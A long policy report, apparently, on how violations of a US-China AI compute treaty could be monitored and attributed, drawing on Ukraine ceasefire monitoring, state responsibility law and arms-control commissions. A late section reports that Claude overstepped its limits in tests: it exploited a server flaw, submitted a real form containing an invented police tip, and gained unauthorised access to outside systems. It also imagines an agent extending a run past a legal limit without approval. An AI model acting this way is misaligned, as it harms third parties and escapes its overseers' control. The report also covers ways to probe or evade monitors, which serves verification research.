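The totals count rifle fire together with artillery, so they can hide changes in the more serious violations. In 2018 the monitors attributed 8,470 explosions to heavy weapons such as artillery, mortars and tanks, which was less than 3% of all violations. Total violations fell by 22% that year, while heavy-weapon explosions fell by 75%. In 2019 total violations fell by only 4% and heavy-weapon explosions by 61%, so anyone who followed only the total would have thought that almost nothing had improved. An AI agreement that published a single total of violations would have the same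 problem, because late registers would far outnumber the few suspicious training runs.

The counts also depended on where the monitors could go. A side that keeps monitors out of a village can lower the number of violations they find there, so a low count may reflect obstruction. Areas outside government control accounted for 83% of the restrictions on monitors' movement in 2018, about 90% in 2019 and 96% in 2020. Drones and cameras helped the mission observe places its monitors couldn't reach, but the sides interfered with the equipment. Drones encountered probable jamming 25 times between 27 July and 9 August 2020. The OSCE's *Status Report* (2021) lists 92 cases in two weeks of late 2021, when people also shot at the drones eleven times.

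The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine did not name the side that fired because it had no mandate to attribute responsibility, according to *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025). *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* (Verjee and Sticher) adds that the mission could continue only if all the states concerned, including Russia, approved, so its leaders avoided direct attribution even when they could have inferred who was responsible. The underlying difficulty, according to *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland, 2021), was that Russia helped to decide the mission's instructions even though most international organisations did not officially treat it as a party to the conflict.

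The mission did come close to naming violators in some of its statistics. It reported, for instance, that about 75% of the misplaced weapons it saw in 2019 were in areas outside government control. Despite its careful neutrality, the mission was still drawn into the dispute. In 2018 the magazine *Foreign Policy* quoted its deputy head, Alexander Hug, as saying the mission had seen no direct evidence of Russian involvement in eastern Ukraine. The magazine later removed the remark, explaining that it did not convey what Hug had meant.

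The body that would run the draft AI agreement could also avoid accusing a country of a violation, because its Executive Council works by consensus too. But the United States and China would both have the technical body's information, so either could make the accusation itself.

Härtel and colleagues conclude that the mission made a net positive contribution to de-escalation between 2014 and 2019. They base this on assessments by journalists, politicians and analysts, since nobody can observe the same war without monitors. The evidence of local benefits is easier to accept. In 2021 the mission passed security guarantees between the sides so that crews could repair or maintain 101 water, power, gas and communications sites, which served more than five million people.

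The counts gave little early warning of the invasion. The monitors recorded 14,655 violations in the four weeks to 12 December 2021, 5,845 in the next four weeks (OSCE, 2022), and 3,049 in the two weeks from 10 to 23 January (OSCE, 24 January 2022). Small violations were therefore less frequent a month before the invasion than in early December, and they rose steeply only from about 17 February, a week before it began. A government planning a flagrant breach has no particular reason to commit more small ones until it is almost ready, and it may prefer a quiet period first. The same would apply to a state preparing a large illegal training run.

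### Whether naming the violator deters

Verjee and Sticher think the mission's failure to attribute violations was a fundamental weakness. Western governments mostly condemned the Russian-backed separatists, while Russia and its allies condemned Ukraine, and neither group had to respond to an authoritative finding against the side it supported. Supporters rarely condemned violations by their own side, though such condemnation would probably have mattered more. Verjee and Sticher therefore want any new mission to have explicit authority to name violators publicly. Charap and colleagues also blame the lack of accountability, but they take this to include the lack of sanctions and of any procedure for judging incidents.

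Naming violators can deter violations only if the monitors identify the violator correctly, other people believe them, and someone with influence penalizes the violator. In Ukraine the mission did not identify violators, so we can learn little from that case about what would have happened if it had named them.

Sri Lanka is a better test. In February 2002 the government and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state, signed a ceasefire to be monitored by a mission from the Nordic countries. The monitors took complaints from the public and ruled on whether each described a violation and which side had committed it. They ruled against the Tigers more than 3,000 times, often for recruiting children, and against the government a few hundred times. The Tigers went on recruiting children, and by 2006 the two sides were at war again. The government formally ended the agreement in January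 2008.

Naming violations did not save that ceasefire, though it may have prevented some. The mission also lost most of its staff after the European Union penalised the Tigers in 2006 by putting them on its list of terrorist organisations. The Tigers then refused to accept monitors from EU countries, so the Swedes, Danes and Finns left and a small group of Norwegians and Icelanders remained. The listing was a political decision by the EU and not a ruling by the mission, but it still weakened the mission, which could work only with both sides' consent.

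Monitors can publish their rulings without constantly denouncing the parties. Verjee examined 99 press releases from the missions in Sri Lanka and Kosovo and found that monitors used many forms of persuasion besides condemnation, including praise for good conduct. The study did not measure whether the press releases changed anyone's behaviour.

On this evidence, naming a violator helps only if someone can act on it and the monitors can keep working despite the reaction. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have trouble meeting either condition, because neither country has a patron whose disapproval it fears, and either could expel the other's inspectors. Naming would probably work better against a company, whose own government can fine it or shut down its data centre. Naming would also require good independent evidence. Charap and colleagues say that a neutral monitor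 must have its own sources of information, even when both sides already have better ones.

A vague rule makes it even harder to name a violator. Charap and colleagues found that the Minsk agreements did not define coordinates for the security zone and were unclear about the withdrawal of heavy weapons, so each side could defend its own reading. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft AI agreement is far more precise, but it is still unresolved where one training run ends and the next begins, which leaves a similar gap.

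### Whether joint commissions contain small incidents

In a joint commission, the two sides discuss incidents directly and may settle them without a public finding. The nuclear powers' consultative commissions did similar work for arms control. Charap and colleagues reviewed research on ceasefires after wars between states and concluded that joint commissions appear to be the most useful way to resolve disputes. Verjee and Sticher recommend one for Ukraine so that officers on both sides can manage minor infractions without going through their political leaders.

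The Ukrainian record doesn't obviously support this. The mission counted 320,130 violations in 2016 and 401,336 in 2017, while Russian officers still served in the Joint Centre. After they left, the count fell to 312,554 and then to 299,633. Other things changed in those years, so the figures can't show that the Centre did harm, but they give no sign that it reduced violence. Ukraine evidently saw some value in the Centre. According to Euromaidan Press' *New Ukraine ceasefire agreement officializes Donetsk-Luhansk militaries* (2020), Ukraine invited Russia to return in September 2019, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy repeated the offer to Vladimir Putin that December.

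The ceasefire in the Nuba Mountains of central Sudan is the most encouraging case. The government and the local branch of the rebel movement signed it in January 2002. Small teams, each with a member from both sides and an unarmed international monitor, went together to the sites of alleged incidents. Because both sides had seen the same evidence, they could often settle the complaint on the spot. The ceasefire held until a national peace agreement replaced it in 2005. However, the area was small and both sides had reasons to want quiet, so the joint teams may deserve only part of the credit.

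Lebanon shows how a party can bypass a commission. The November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah set up a committee, chaired by the United States, with France, Israel, Lebanon and the UN peacekeeping force as members. It was supposed to receive reports of violations and help to deal with them. Israel continued to strike targets in Lebanon that it described as threats, and in the first year UN peacekeepers counted more than 10,000 Israeli violations of Lebanese airspace and territory. Israel accused Hezbollah of rebuilding its forces. A committee cannot contain an incident if one side has already responded with an air strike, and an AI commission would have the same problem if governments announced sanctions before presenting their evidence.

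The largest drop in recorded ceasefire violations in Ukraine came after the two sides agreed to restrain their own forces. Before that, they had often recommitted to the ceasefire. Five recommitments in 2018 reduced violations by an average of 77%, but after fifteen days violations were above their previous level. Two more in 2019 lasted four days and forty days.

In July 2020 they added specific measures, set out in the OSCE's *Press Statement of Special Representative Grau* (2020). Each side would discipline those who broke the ceasefire and notify the negotiators' co-ordinator, who would inform everyone else. The Joint Centre would help co-ordinate responses, and troops could return fire against an offensive only if their leadership ordered it. The mission recorded 8,094 violations in the two weeks before the measures took effect and 256 in the next two weeks, most of those on two days.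 Two months later the two-week figure was 120 (OSCE, 2020).

That is a fall of 97%, and it happened without the monitors naming anyone. It lasted much longer than the earlier promises, although by early December 2021 the fortnightly count was back at 7,322, about nine-tenths of the old level. The timing suggests the sides could control most of the shooting when they wanted to. It is hard to say how much the individual measures contributed, since both leaderships had to want a quieter front before they would agree to them. A similar rule for AI would require a government to act against its own company and tell the other governments what it had done, which sounds more achievable than a joint verdict on who was to blame.

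### How monitoring can encourage violations

Monitoring can also give people new reasons to break a ceasefire. Verjee, who helped run ceasefire oversight in South Sudan before becoming a researcher, developed this argument in a *Cooperation and Conflict* article that forms part of the dissertation. The article describes four ways this could happen.

A party to a ceasefire may commit a violation to send a message, knowing the monitors will pass it on. It may want to change how the monitors work, for example by making an area too dangerous to patrol. It may also be testing what they can detect, or whether anyone will object, which political scientists call checking for audience costs. All four motives have plausible counterparts in an AI agreement. A state annoyed by new chip export controls could update its registers late to show displeasure, or start a slightly oversized training run to learn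 whether the technical body notices and whether other governments care.

Testing is especially worrying because a few trials can reveal a lot. Suppose a state thinks the monitors detect either 90% of small violations or only 30%, and considers the two equally likely. It commits some trial violations and hears nothing:

- after one: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% chance that detection is weak
- after three: 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.1³) = 99.7%

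After three small violations, a state can be almost certain whether monitors detect violations of that kind, provided that it would have heard about any detection. Monitors who publish every incident the next day give it that information. They could publish less often, or leave out how they learned of each incident, but this would make their work harder for other parties to check. The choice is easier for trivial violations such as late paperwork, because a state gains little from knowing that inspectors notice them.

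Verjee argues that remote sensors create a new class of low-risk violations, because shooting down or jamming a drone is much less risky than attacking a patrol. The 92 episodes of probable jamming in two weeks fit this argument well. Sensors may also devalue older monitoring methods and inadvertently improve the parties' own military abilities. Charap and colleagues recommend that any new agreement treat interference with sensors as a violation in itself. An AI agreement should probably do the same, because otherwise the easiest way to hide a run would be to cause an unexplained fault in the power meter.

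Publishing information can also have direct military effects. In January 2017, Hug told journalists that Ukrainian forces had set up new positions near a water-filtering station outside Donetsk. Fighting followed, and the Ukrainian news site *Ukrainska Pravda* suggested that his remark had revealed the positions and provoked the attack. Härtel and colleagues do not endorse the allegation, but they note that it hurt the mission whether or not it was true. They also credit the mission with helping to get the station repaired.

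The article that sets out the four mechanisms is theoretical and does not test them on a particular conflict. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Verjee draws on archives and more than 100 interviews, and finds examples from Kosovo, South Sudan and Ukraine. These examples can establish that monitoring sometimes provokes a violation, but not how often, or whether it prevents more violations than it provokes. Verjee does not dispute that monitored ceasefires generally last longer. The work is a stronger argument for care in publishing findings and protecting equipment than for doing without monitors.

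### What the comparative studies can establish

Most comparative research links monitoring to better outcomes. Verjee describes the presence of outside monitors as the factor most strongly correlated with how long a ceasefire lasts, and Charap and colleagues also found monitoring associated with more durable peace. Researchers suggest this is because monitoring gives the sides more to lose from a violation, makes cheating harder to hide, and helps them distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks before they retaliate. This last effect would be the most useful for small violations of an AI agreement, because so many of them would be accidents.

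But organisations don't send missions at random, and this makes the correlation hard to interpret. Imagine 100 ceasefires. In half of them the parties want peace and 80% survive, while in the other half they are less committed and 40% survive. Suppose also that monitoring has no effect, and that missions go to 40 of the committed pairs and 10 of the others because the committed ones are readier to let monitors in:

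- monitored ceasefires that survive: 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 = 36 of 50, or 72%
- unmonitored ceasefires that survive: 10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 24 of 50, or 48%

Monitoring that had no effect would appear to improve survival by 24 percentage points. Monitoring can also appear harmful when it helps. If missions went mainly to the hard cases, with the numbers reversed, and raised survival by ten percentage points wherever they went, 58% of monitored ceasefires would survive, compared with 72% of unmonitored ones.

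Researchers can compare ceasefires that were similarly difficult at the start, but they have to guess how committed the parties were. The political scientist Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases after civil wars. If the same is true of ceasefire monitors, simply comparing ceasefires with and without them understates their value. For AI, a similar comparison could easily overstate the value of monitoring, since a state that intends to comply has less to lose by accepting intrusive inspections.

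More monitoring does not always improve compliance. The OSCE mission used more drones, cameras and other sensors than any ceasefire mission before it. Verjee and Sticher studied the period before the 2022 invasion and found that this equipment greatly increased what the monitors could see but had little effect on whether the parties complied. Nobody did much with the additional information. The sensors described in the previous section could have similarly little effect if governments install them without agreeing how to respond to an alarm.

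### Where shelling and training runs differ

An explosion is loud. Both sides and the local residents know that something has happened, and the dispute is about who did it. At a declared data centre it's the other way round. Everyone knows who operates the site and in which country it stands, but they may disagree about whether a violation took place at all. The 60% run in the earlier example is a dispute of this sort. Counting is therefore the hard part there, and naming is comparatively easy once the facts are in. (A hidden site or a run on rented chips can leave both in doubt, and then the legal rules on when a state answers for a private company come into play.)

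Ceasefire violations are also frequent enough to show trends. The monitors in Ukraine could tell within days that a new promise had reduced the firing by three-quarters. An AI agreement that produced 29 alarms a year, as in the earlier example, would have about one every two weeks. If alarms arrived at random, about a third of two-week periods would have none, so a quiet two weeks would not show that violations had fallen. Even a real fall by half might take a year or more to detect. Governments would have to judge suspicious runs individually, with much less evidence than a trend would provide.

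Ceasefire violations also differ from AI violations in what the violator gains. Most shots fired across a front line achieve nothing lasting, so the mission could record hundreds of thousands of them while it waited for the sides to calm down. Some violations, such as digging a trench closer to the enemy, do bring a lasting advantage, but monitors can often see the trench and demand that troops abandon it. A trained model is easier to keep and to hide. By the time a commission noticed a pattern of oversized training runs, the state responsible might already have the models it wanted.

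Late registers and miscounted chips are much more like gunfire in Ukraine. They would be frequent, mostly harmless and easy to establish, and a rising number from one country would be worth discussing. The technical body could publish each state's yearly totals by type, so that a change in the serious ones remained visible. A suspicious training run would need a different procedure, with an investigation that starts before the run ends and a decision about who was responsible.

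## Deciding whether a state, a company or an accident is responsible

An investigation of a suspicious training run has to establish what happened, who did it, whether they meant to, and whether a state is responsible. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. Suppose reliable chip logs show that the example site used 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth over the limit. Inspectors then know what happened, but the logs would look the same whether an engineer had miscalculated, a customer had lied to the operator, or a ministry had ordered the run. An intercepted message in which an official orders an oversized run shows intent and state involvement, but it doesn't establish that the run took place.

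If a government is 90% sure of each of the four answers, assuming the earlier ones are right, it can be only 66% sure (0.9⁴) of the whole accusation. Leaving out the claim about intent raises this to 73%. A government should therefore allege no more than it needs to, and it often doesn't need to allege intent.

### When a private act counts as the state's

The standard rules on state responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. Courts and governments rely heavily on the articles, even though they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles set no general requirement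 of intent, so an honest miscount at a government laboratory is a breach unless the treaty in question requires intent.

Article 4 attributes the actions of a state's organs, including its ministries, army and police, to the state. Article 7 applies this even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. A military laboratory that trained an oversized model against orders would therefore still put the state in breach.

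It is harder to attribute a private company's actions to a state. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the court declined to use it for state responsibility in 2007.

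A company's training run would be an act of the state if the state had instructed the company to carry out that particular run, but not merely because the state provided cheap electricity or subsidised chips, or owned shares in the company. This standard is hard for an accuser to meet, since officials can give instructions orally and an ambitious company may guess what they want without any instruction.

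Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes the state's if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and Iranian authorities had decided to maintain it, the court treated the occupation as an act of the state. The International Law Commission distinguishes adoption from mere endorsement, so a state probably does not adopt a company's illegal training run when a minister defends the company in the press, but it might if a ministry takes over the resulting model and uses it.

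### The duty to prevent violations

A state that did not carry out an act may still have failed to prevent it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court added that an injured state may rely more on circumstantial evidence when another state controls the territory, because it cannot collect direct proof there. But the court also said that control of a territory does not in itself prove knowledge of what happens there.

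The court again kept the two grounds apart in its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent them by not using its influence over the killers. Such duties usually require states to make a reasonable effort, not to achieve a particular result. How much effort is reasonable depends on the danger. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal advised that states sponsoring private mining companies must take more care over riskier activities, and that the standard can rise as scientists learn more.

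Without a treaty, probably no duty of this kind covers an oversized training run, because such a run harms nobody directly. An AI agreement would have to create the duty and define reasonable effort, which would include at least a licensing system, inspections and penalties. If a state had these in place, its responsibility would depend on what the government knew and when. At 60% utilisation, the example run crosses the limit 3.8 days before it ends. A government that learned of this on the day and did nothing would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if it learned a week after the run had finished, then secured the model, and had not deliberately avoided finding out sooner.

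### Rented chips

Many developers train models on chips they rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to its data centres, so the developer and the provider each hold part of the evidence. The developer knows what the chips computed. The provider knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but security features may hide the code and data from it.

For the example run, the provider's bill would show about 555,000 chip-hours, which fits both a legal run at 40% utilisation and an illegal one at 60%. The bill can still provide a warning. A thousand chips working at full speed would need 278,000 chip-hours, or 11.6 days, to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so no customer could break the limit on that site any sooner. If the treaty required providers to alert their government at 278,000 chip-hours, inspectors would have more than a week to examine the code before a run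 at 60% utilisation exceeded the limit. Providers would also report many legal runs, so an alert should prompt questions rather than an accusation.

A customer could avoid this by dividing the work among providers. If it used 4×10²³ FLOP at each of three, the total would be 1.2×10²⁴, but no provider would see even half the limit. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder than training it in one place, though a developer can do it in stages by moving the model from one provider to the next. Only the customer, or a body that compares all three providers' records, could calculate the total. It would make sense to hold the customer responsible for declaring the total, and each provider responsible for identifying the customer and accurately reporting its own share.

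The conduct of the chip provider or its customer is not automatically the conduct of a state. If both companies are private and nobody in government instructed them, a state can be responsible only for failing in its duty to prevent the violation. The provider's government can shut off the chips. The customer's government, if different, can obtain the customer's records and order it to stop.

### Staff, chips and owner in three countries

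The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to stop its own part of a project spread over three countries like this one, but only if the project is restricted research. Extending this rule to training runs would work if the three governments cooperated. The country with the chips has the logs, the company's country has the contracts and internal messages, and the employee's country can question the one person who knows why the run was so large. Working alone, each government might honestly report finding no proof of a violation.

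The general law of state responsibility helps only a little. Article 47 of the Commission's articles lets an injured state hold each of several states responsible for the same wrongful act, and Article 16 covers a state that knowingly assists another's wrongful act. But in this project each state may have failed at a different task, and perhaps none knew enough to count as assisting another. International lawyers have since proposed more detailed principles on shared responsibility to cover what the articles leave out.

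Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves. An AI agreement could similarly hold the country where the chips are located responsible first, since it can stop the training run fastest, and let it recover its costs from the other countries involved.

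### Making states answer for everything on their territory

States can also agree in advance to take responsibility for private acts. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, they are responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Such special rules are lawful, and according to the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*, a treaty's "tailor-made" system generally prevails over the general rules where the two conflict.

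An AI agreement that held states responsible for any illegal training run on their territory would make attribution much simpler. An accuser would need to prove only that an illegal run took place and where, not that the government secretly ordered it. Governments would also have a strong reason to watch their own companies.

But the rule treats a government that a company deceived in the same way as one that planned the violation. Other states would lose the information they most need to decide whether the agreement is still worth keeping. The rule could also discourage self-reporting, because a ministry that reported a company's mistake would be admitting to its own breach. Small countries that host data centres for foreign customers would carry risks out of proportion to their power over those customers, and might respond with intrusive surveillance. A hostile government could even rent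 chips abroad through a front company to put the host in breach.

Negotiators could limit these problems by separating repair from punishment. The state where the run takes place would always have to stop it, account for the model and deal with any copies, even if the state was not at fault. Further penalties would depend on whether the state ordered the run, knew about it or applied its controls carelessly. Governments would still argue about what the state knew, but they could contain the model in the meantime.

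### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

The United States and China have tried to restrict conduct in which companies and the state are difficult to separate. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The commitment was political, had no inspections, and did not cover espionage for national security. Whether a theft violated it depended on the purpose of the theft and on what the government knew. Stealing a jet engine design could be permitted if it was for the air force but forbidden if it was for an aircraft manufacturer, and the evidence on the victim's computers would be the same in both cases.

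The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that detected intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government targeted seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

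Several other factors could explain the fall. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and prosecuting corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. The hackers may also have become fewer and more skilful. FireEye thought the military reforms, public exposure and American pressure all contributed. The commitment may well have reinforced a decline that had already started, but the counts cannot show by how much.

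A drop in the number of intrusions may also have reflected a change in method. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two alleged members of a group known as APT10, which had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. One such intrusion could give access to many firms, so fewer intrusions did not necessarily mean less theft. The indictment alleged that the two men worked for a private company, Huaying Haitai, and acted in association with a bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment, and China denied the charges.

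A similar case from the previous year led to a narrower allegation. Prosecutors charged three men connected with the Chinese security firm Boyusec with stealing business information from Siemens and other companies. Private researchers had already linked Boyusec to the same ministry, but the indictment alleged no government role. Prosecutors could identify the men and their employer without trying to prove in court who had instructed them.

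Verifiers could at least count chips and inspect sites under an AI agreement, which was not possible under the 2015 commitment. But a fall in detected violations could still have the same three causes: compliance, concealment, or unrelated changes in the violators' organisations. A fall that began before the agreement would be weak evidence that the agreement worked.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

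The same difficulty arises in a current dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and used resellers to get around geographic restrictions. They also allegedly spread their requests over several providers so that none would notice the full pattern, much as the cloud customer described above might do.

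The agencies accuse the companies of breaking the American developers' terms of use, which are private contracts. No treaty prohibits distillation, and the agencies call it a legitimate and useful research technique in their advisory. They describe the state's role only as "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if that is correct, awareness falls well short of the instructions or control that Article 8 requires. Awareness would be relevant to a duty to prevent such conduct, but China has accepted no such duty here.

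China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry said the accusations had no legal basis and described distillation as a neutral and common practice. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the commerce ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

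Other evidence shows a government that encourages distillation without visibly ordering the disputed acts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. It found that official documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. An American official said that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment. A state could plausibly benefit from AI violations while remaining outside Article 8 if it encouraged a technique publicly and companies then acted on their own initiative.

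A state's responsibility depends on which institution did the work. A separate Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). An army laboratory is a state organ, so if a treaty had banned the practice, China would be responsible for the laboratory's work even without evidence that the government ordered it. If a food-delivery company used the same technique, the only question would be whether China had done enough to prevent it.

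The advisory names models and companies in detail, but part of its timeline is doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. This may be a mistake about dates or about later versions of DeepSeek's models. It doesn't refute the rest of the advisory, but in a treaty dispute the accused government would probably quote that line first.

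### Violations that nobody ordered

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software themselves, could also commit a violation that no person chose. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes several minor examples in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and one form contained an invented tip to the police. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and it responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

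In an earlier and more serious set of cases, several parties contributed to each incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. Claude carried out the intrusions, someone else made the error, and Anthropic was running the model without its usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests. It would be hard to name a single culprit even with complete records.

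Searching the records also took time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, found nothing else of similar severity. The search was thorough, but Anthropic was investigating itself with its own model, so treaty inspectors would want to repeat at least part of it with other tools.

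Now suppose an agent at the example site has instructions to improve a model's test scores, and it extends the training run past the limit without asking anyone. International law does not treat the agent as a person who could be responsible. If an army laboratory deployed it, the natural analogy is with Article 7, under which a state is responsible for organs that exceed their instructions. If a private company deployed it, the government's duty to prevent applies, and inspectors would ask why the agent had permission to extend the run. The fact that the agent acted on its own might reduce the penalty for a first incident, but it shouldn't remove responsibility. Otherwise, states would have a reason to give agents vague instructions and wide permissions.

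*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes preventing such violations by designing AI agents to follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. It argues for attributing the agents' acts to the state that deploys them, through an updated reading of the Commission's articles, and considers legal personhood for AI unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. This allocation of responsibility seems right, but the proposal concentrates on agents that states deploy and sets private ones aside for now. Under an AI agreement, most of the relevant agents would probably belong to companies.

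An agent's refusal also depends on what it knows. Claude's instructions in the security tests described the real internet as a simulation, and a violator could give a treaty-following agent a false description of the run. The violator could also divide the work among agents so that each saw only a part that was legal by itself. Refusals might still be useful evidence. If records showed that one agent had refused to extend a run and an engineer had then switched to another agent that agreed to do it, it would be hard to claim that the violation was an accident.

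### Telling the culprits apart

The table applies these distinctions to the example run. The last column assumes that the treaty requires states to prevent violations but doesn't hold them responsible for everything that happens on their territory.

| Possible culprit | Evidence that would point to it | What a state would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (false alarm) | Chip logs and a rerun of the work both give about 8×10²³ FLOP | Nothing |
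| Operator, by mistake | A software improvement dated after the declaration, with no sign that anyone recalculated | Careless controls, if it had them |
| Operator, on purpose | Two sets of figures, altered logs, instructions to staff to keep quiet | Failing to stop a run it knew or should have known about |
| Cloud customer | Provider's records match what the customer told it; the customer rented more chips elsewhere | The same, for the provider's and the customer's governments |
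| AI agent | Job records show that it extended the run without human approval | The run, if a state organ deployed the agent; otherwise a failure of prevention |
| Intruder | Stolen passwords, unfamiliar logins, a copy of the model sent outside | Careless controls; the run itself, for a state that sent the intruder |
| Government | An order, officials who set the size of the run, delivery of the model to a ministry | The run |

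Evidence is useful here to the extent that it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose inspectors have confirmed the 60% figure and have narrowed the explanations to an operator's mistake (60% likely), a deliberate act by the operator (25%) and a government order (15%). They then learn that a defence ministry received the model within a day. If that would happen in 2% of mistakes, 10% of deliberate company violations and 60% of government orders, the probabilities become:

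- mistake: 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 9% of the total
- company on purpose: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, or 20%
- government order: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090, or 71%

One delivery record has raised the probability of a government order from 15% to 71%, while a more accurate power reading would not have changed it. There is still a substantial chance, 29%, that the government gave no order. But if the ministry keeps and uses the model after learning how the company made it, the state may have adopted the run under Article 11, and the accuser might not need to prove an order.

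Inspectors should secure messages, job records and access logs first, because a suspect can delete them in minutes. The operator or its government may refuse to hand them over. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation, or presume from it that a substantive violation took place, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Treating refusal as a procedural violation is safer in a small case, since a government may be protecting commercial or military secrets unrelated to the run.

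## Raising a suspicion in private

A government that suspects another of an illegal training run can ask it to explain before accusing it publicly. An accusation is hard to withdraw, and an innocent explanation is often more likely. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow each set up a consultative commission for such questions. Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) explains that the treaties had no independent organisation to collect data or settle disputes. Each government therefore judged the other's compliance for itself and could use the commission to test its suspicions.

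### How a consultative commission works

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt mainly with the two SALT I agreements of 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the other agreement temporarily froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The commission met in secret, but two men who had led the American side, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, described its work at a closed hearing. The declassified transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

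Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could request an extra session or write to the other between sessions. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lists eight sessions in the first three years, each lasting about two to eleven weeks.

A government could raise any question about compliance, and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This wording let it ask about something odd without alleging a violation. The commission spent most of its time writing detailed procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher so that nobody could quickly reuse it. In Washington, the president decided which suspicions to raise after intelligence and policy officials had reviewed them. Buchheim thought a question wasn't worth asking if it would expose an intelligence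 source, annoy people over something trivial, or tie up more intelligence resources than the answer justified.

The commission's rules allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous finding before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. Buchheim added that the Soviets would put up with almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to hearing it in public.

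### What the two sides asked

The Americans first raised compliance questions at an extra session in early 1975. The State Department published an account of the questions in July 1979, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed it with the hearing. These are most of them:

| Question | Asked by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile bases | US | Explanation: they were launch-control posts |
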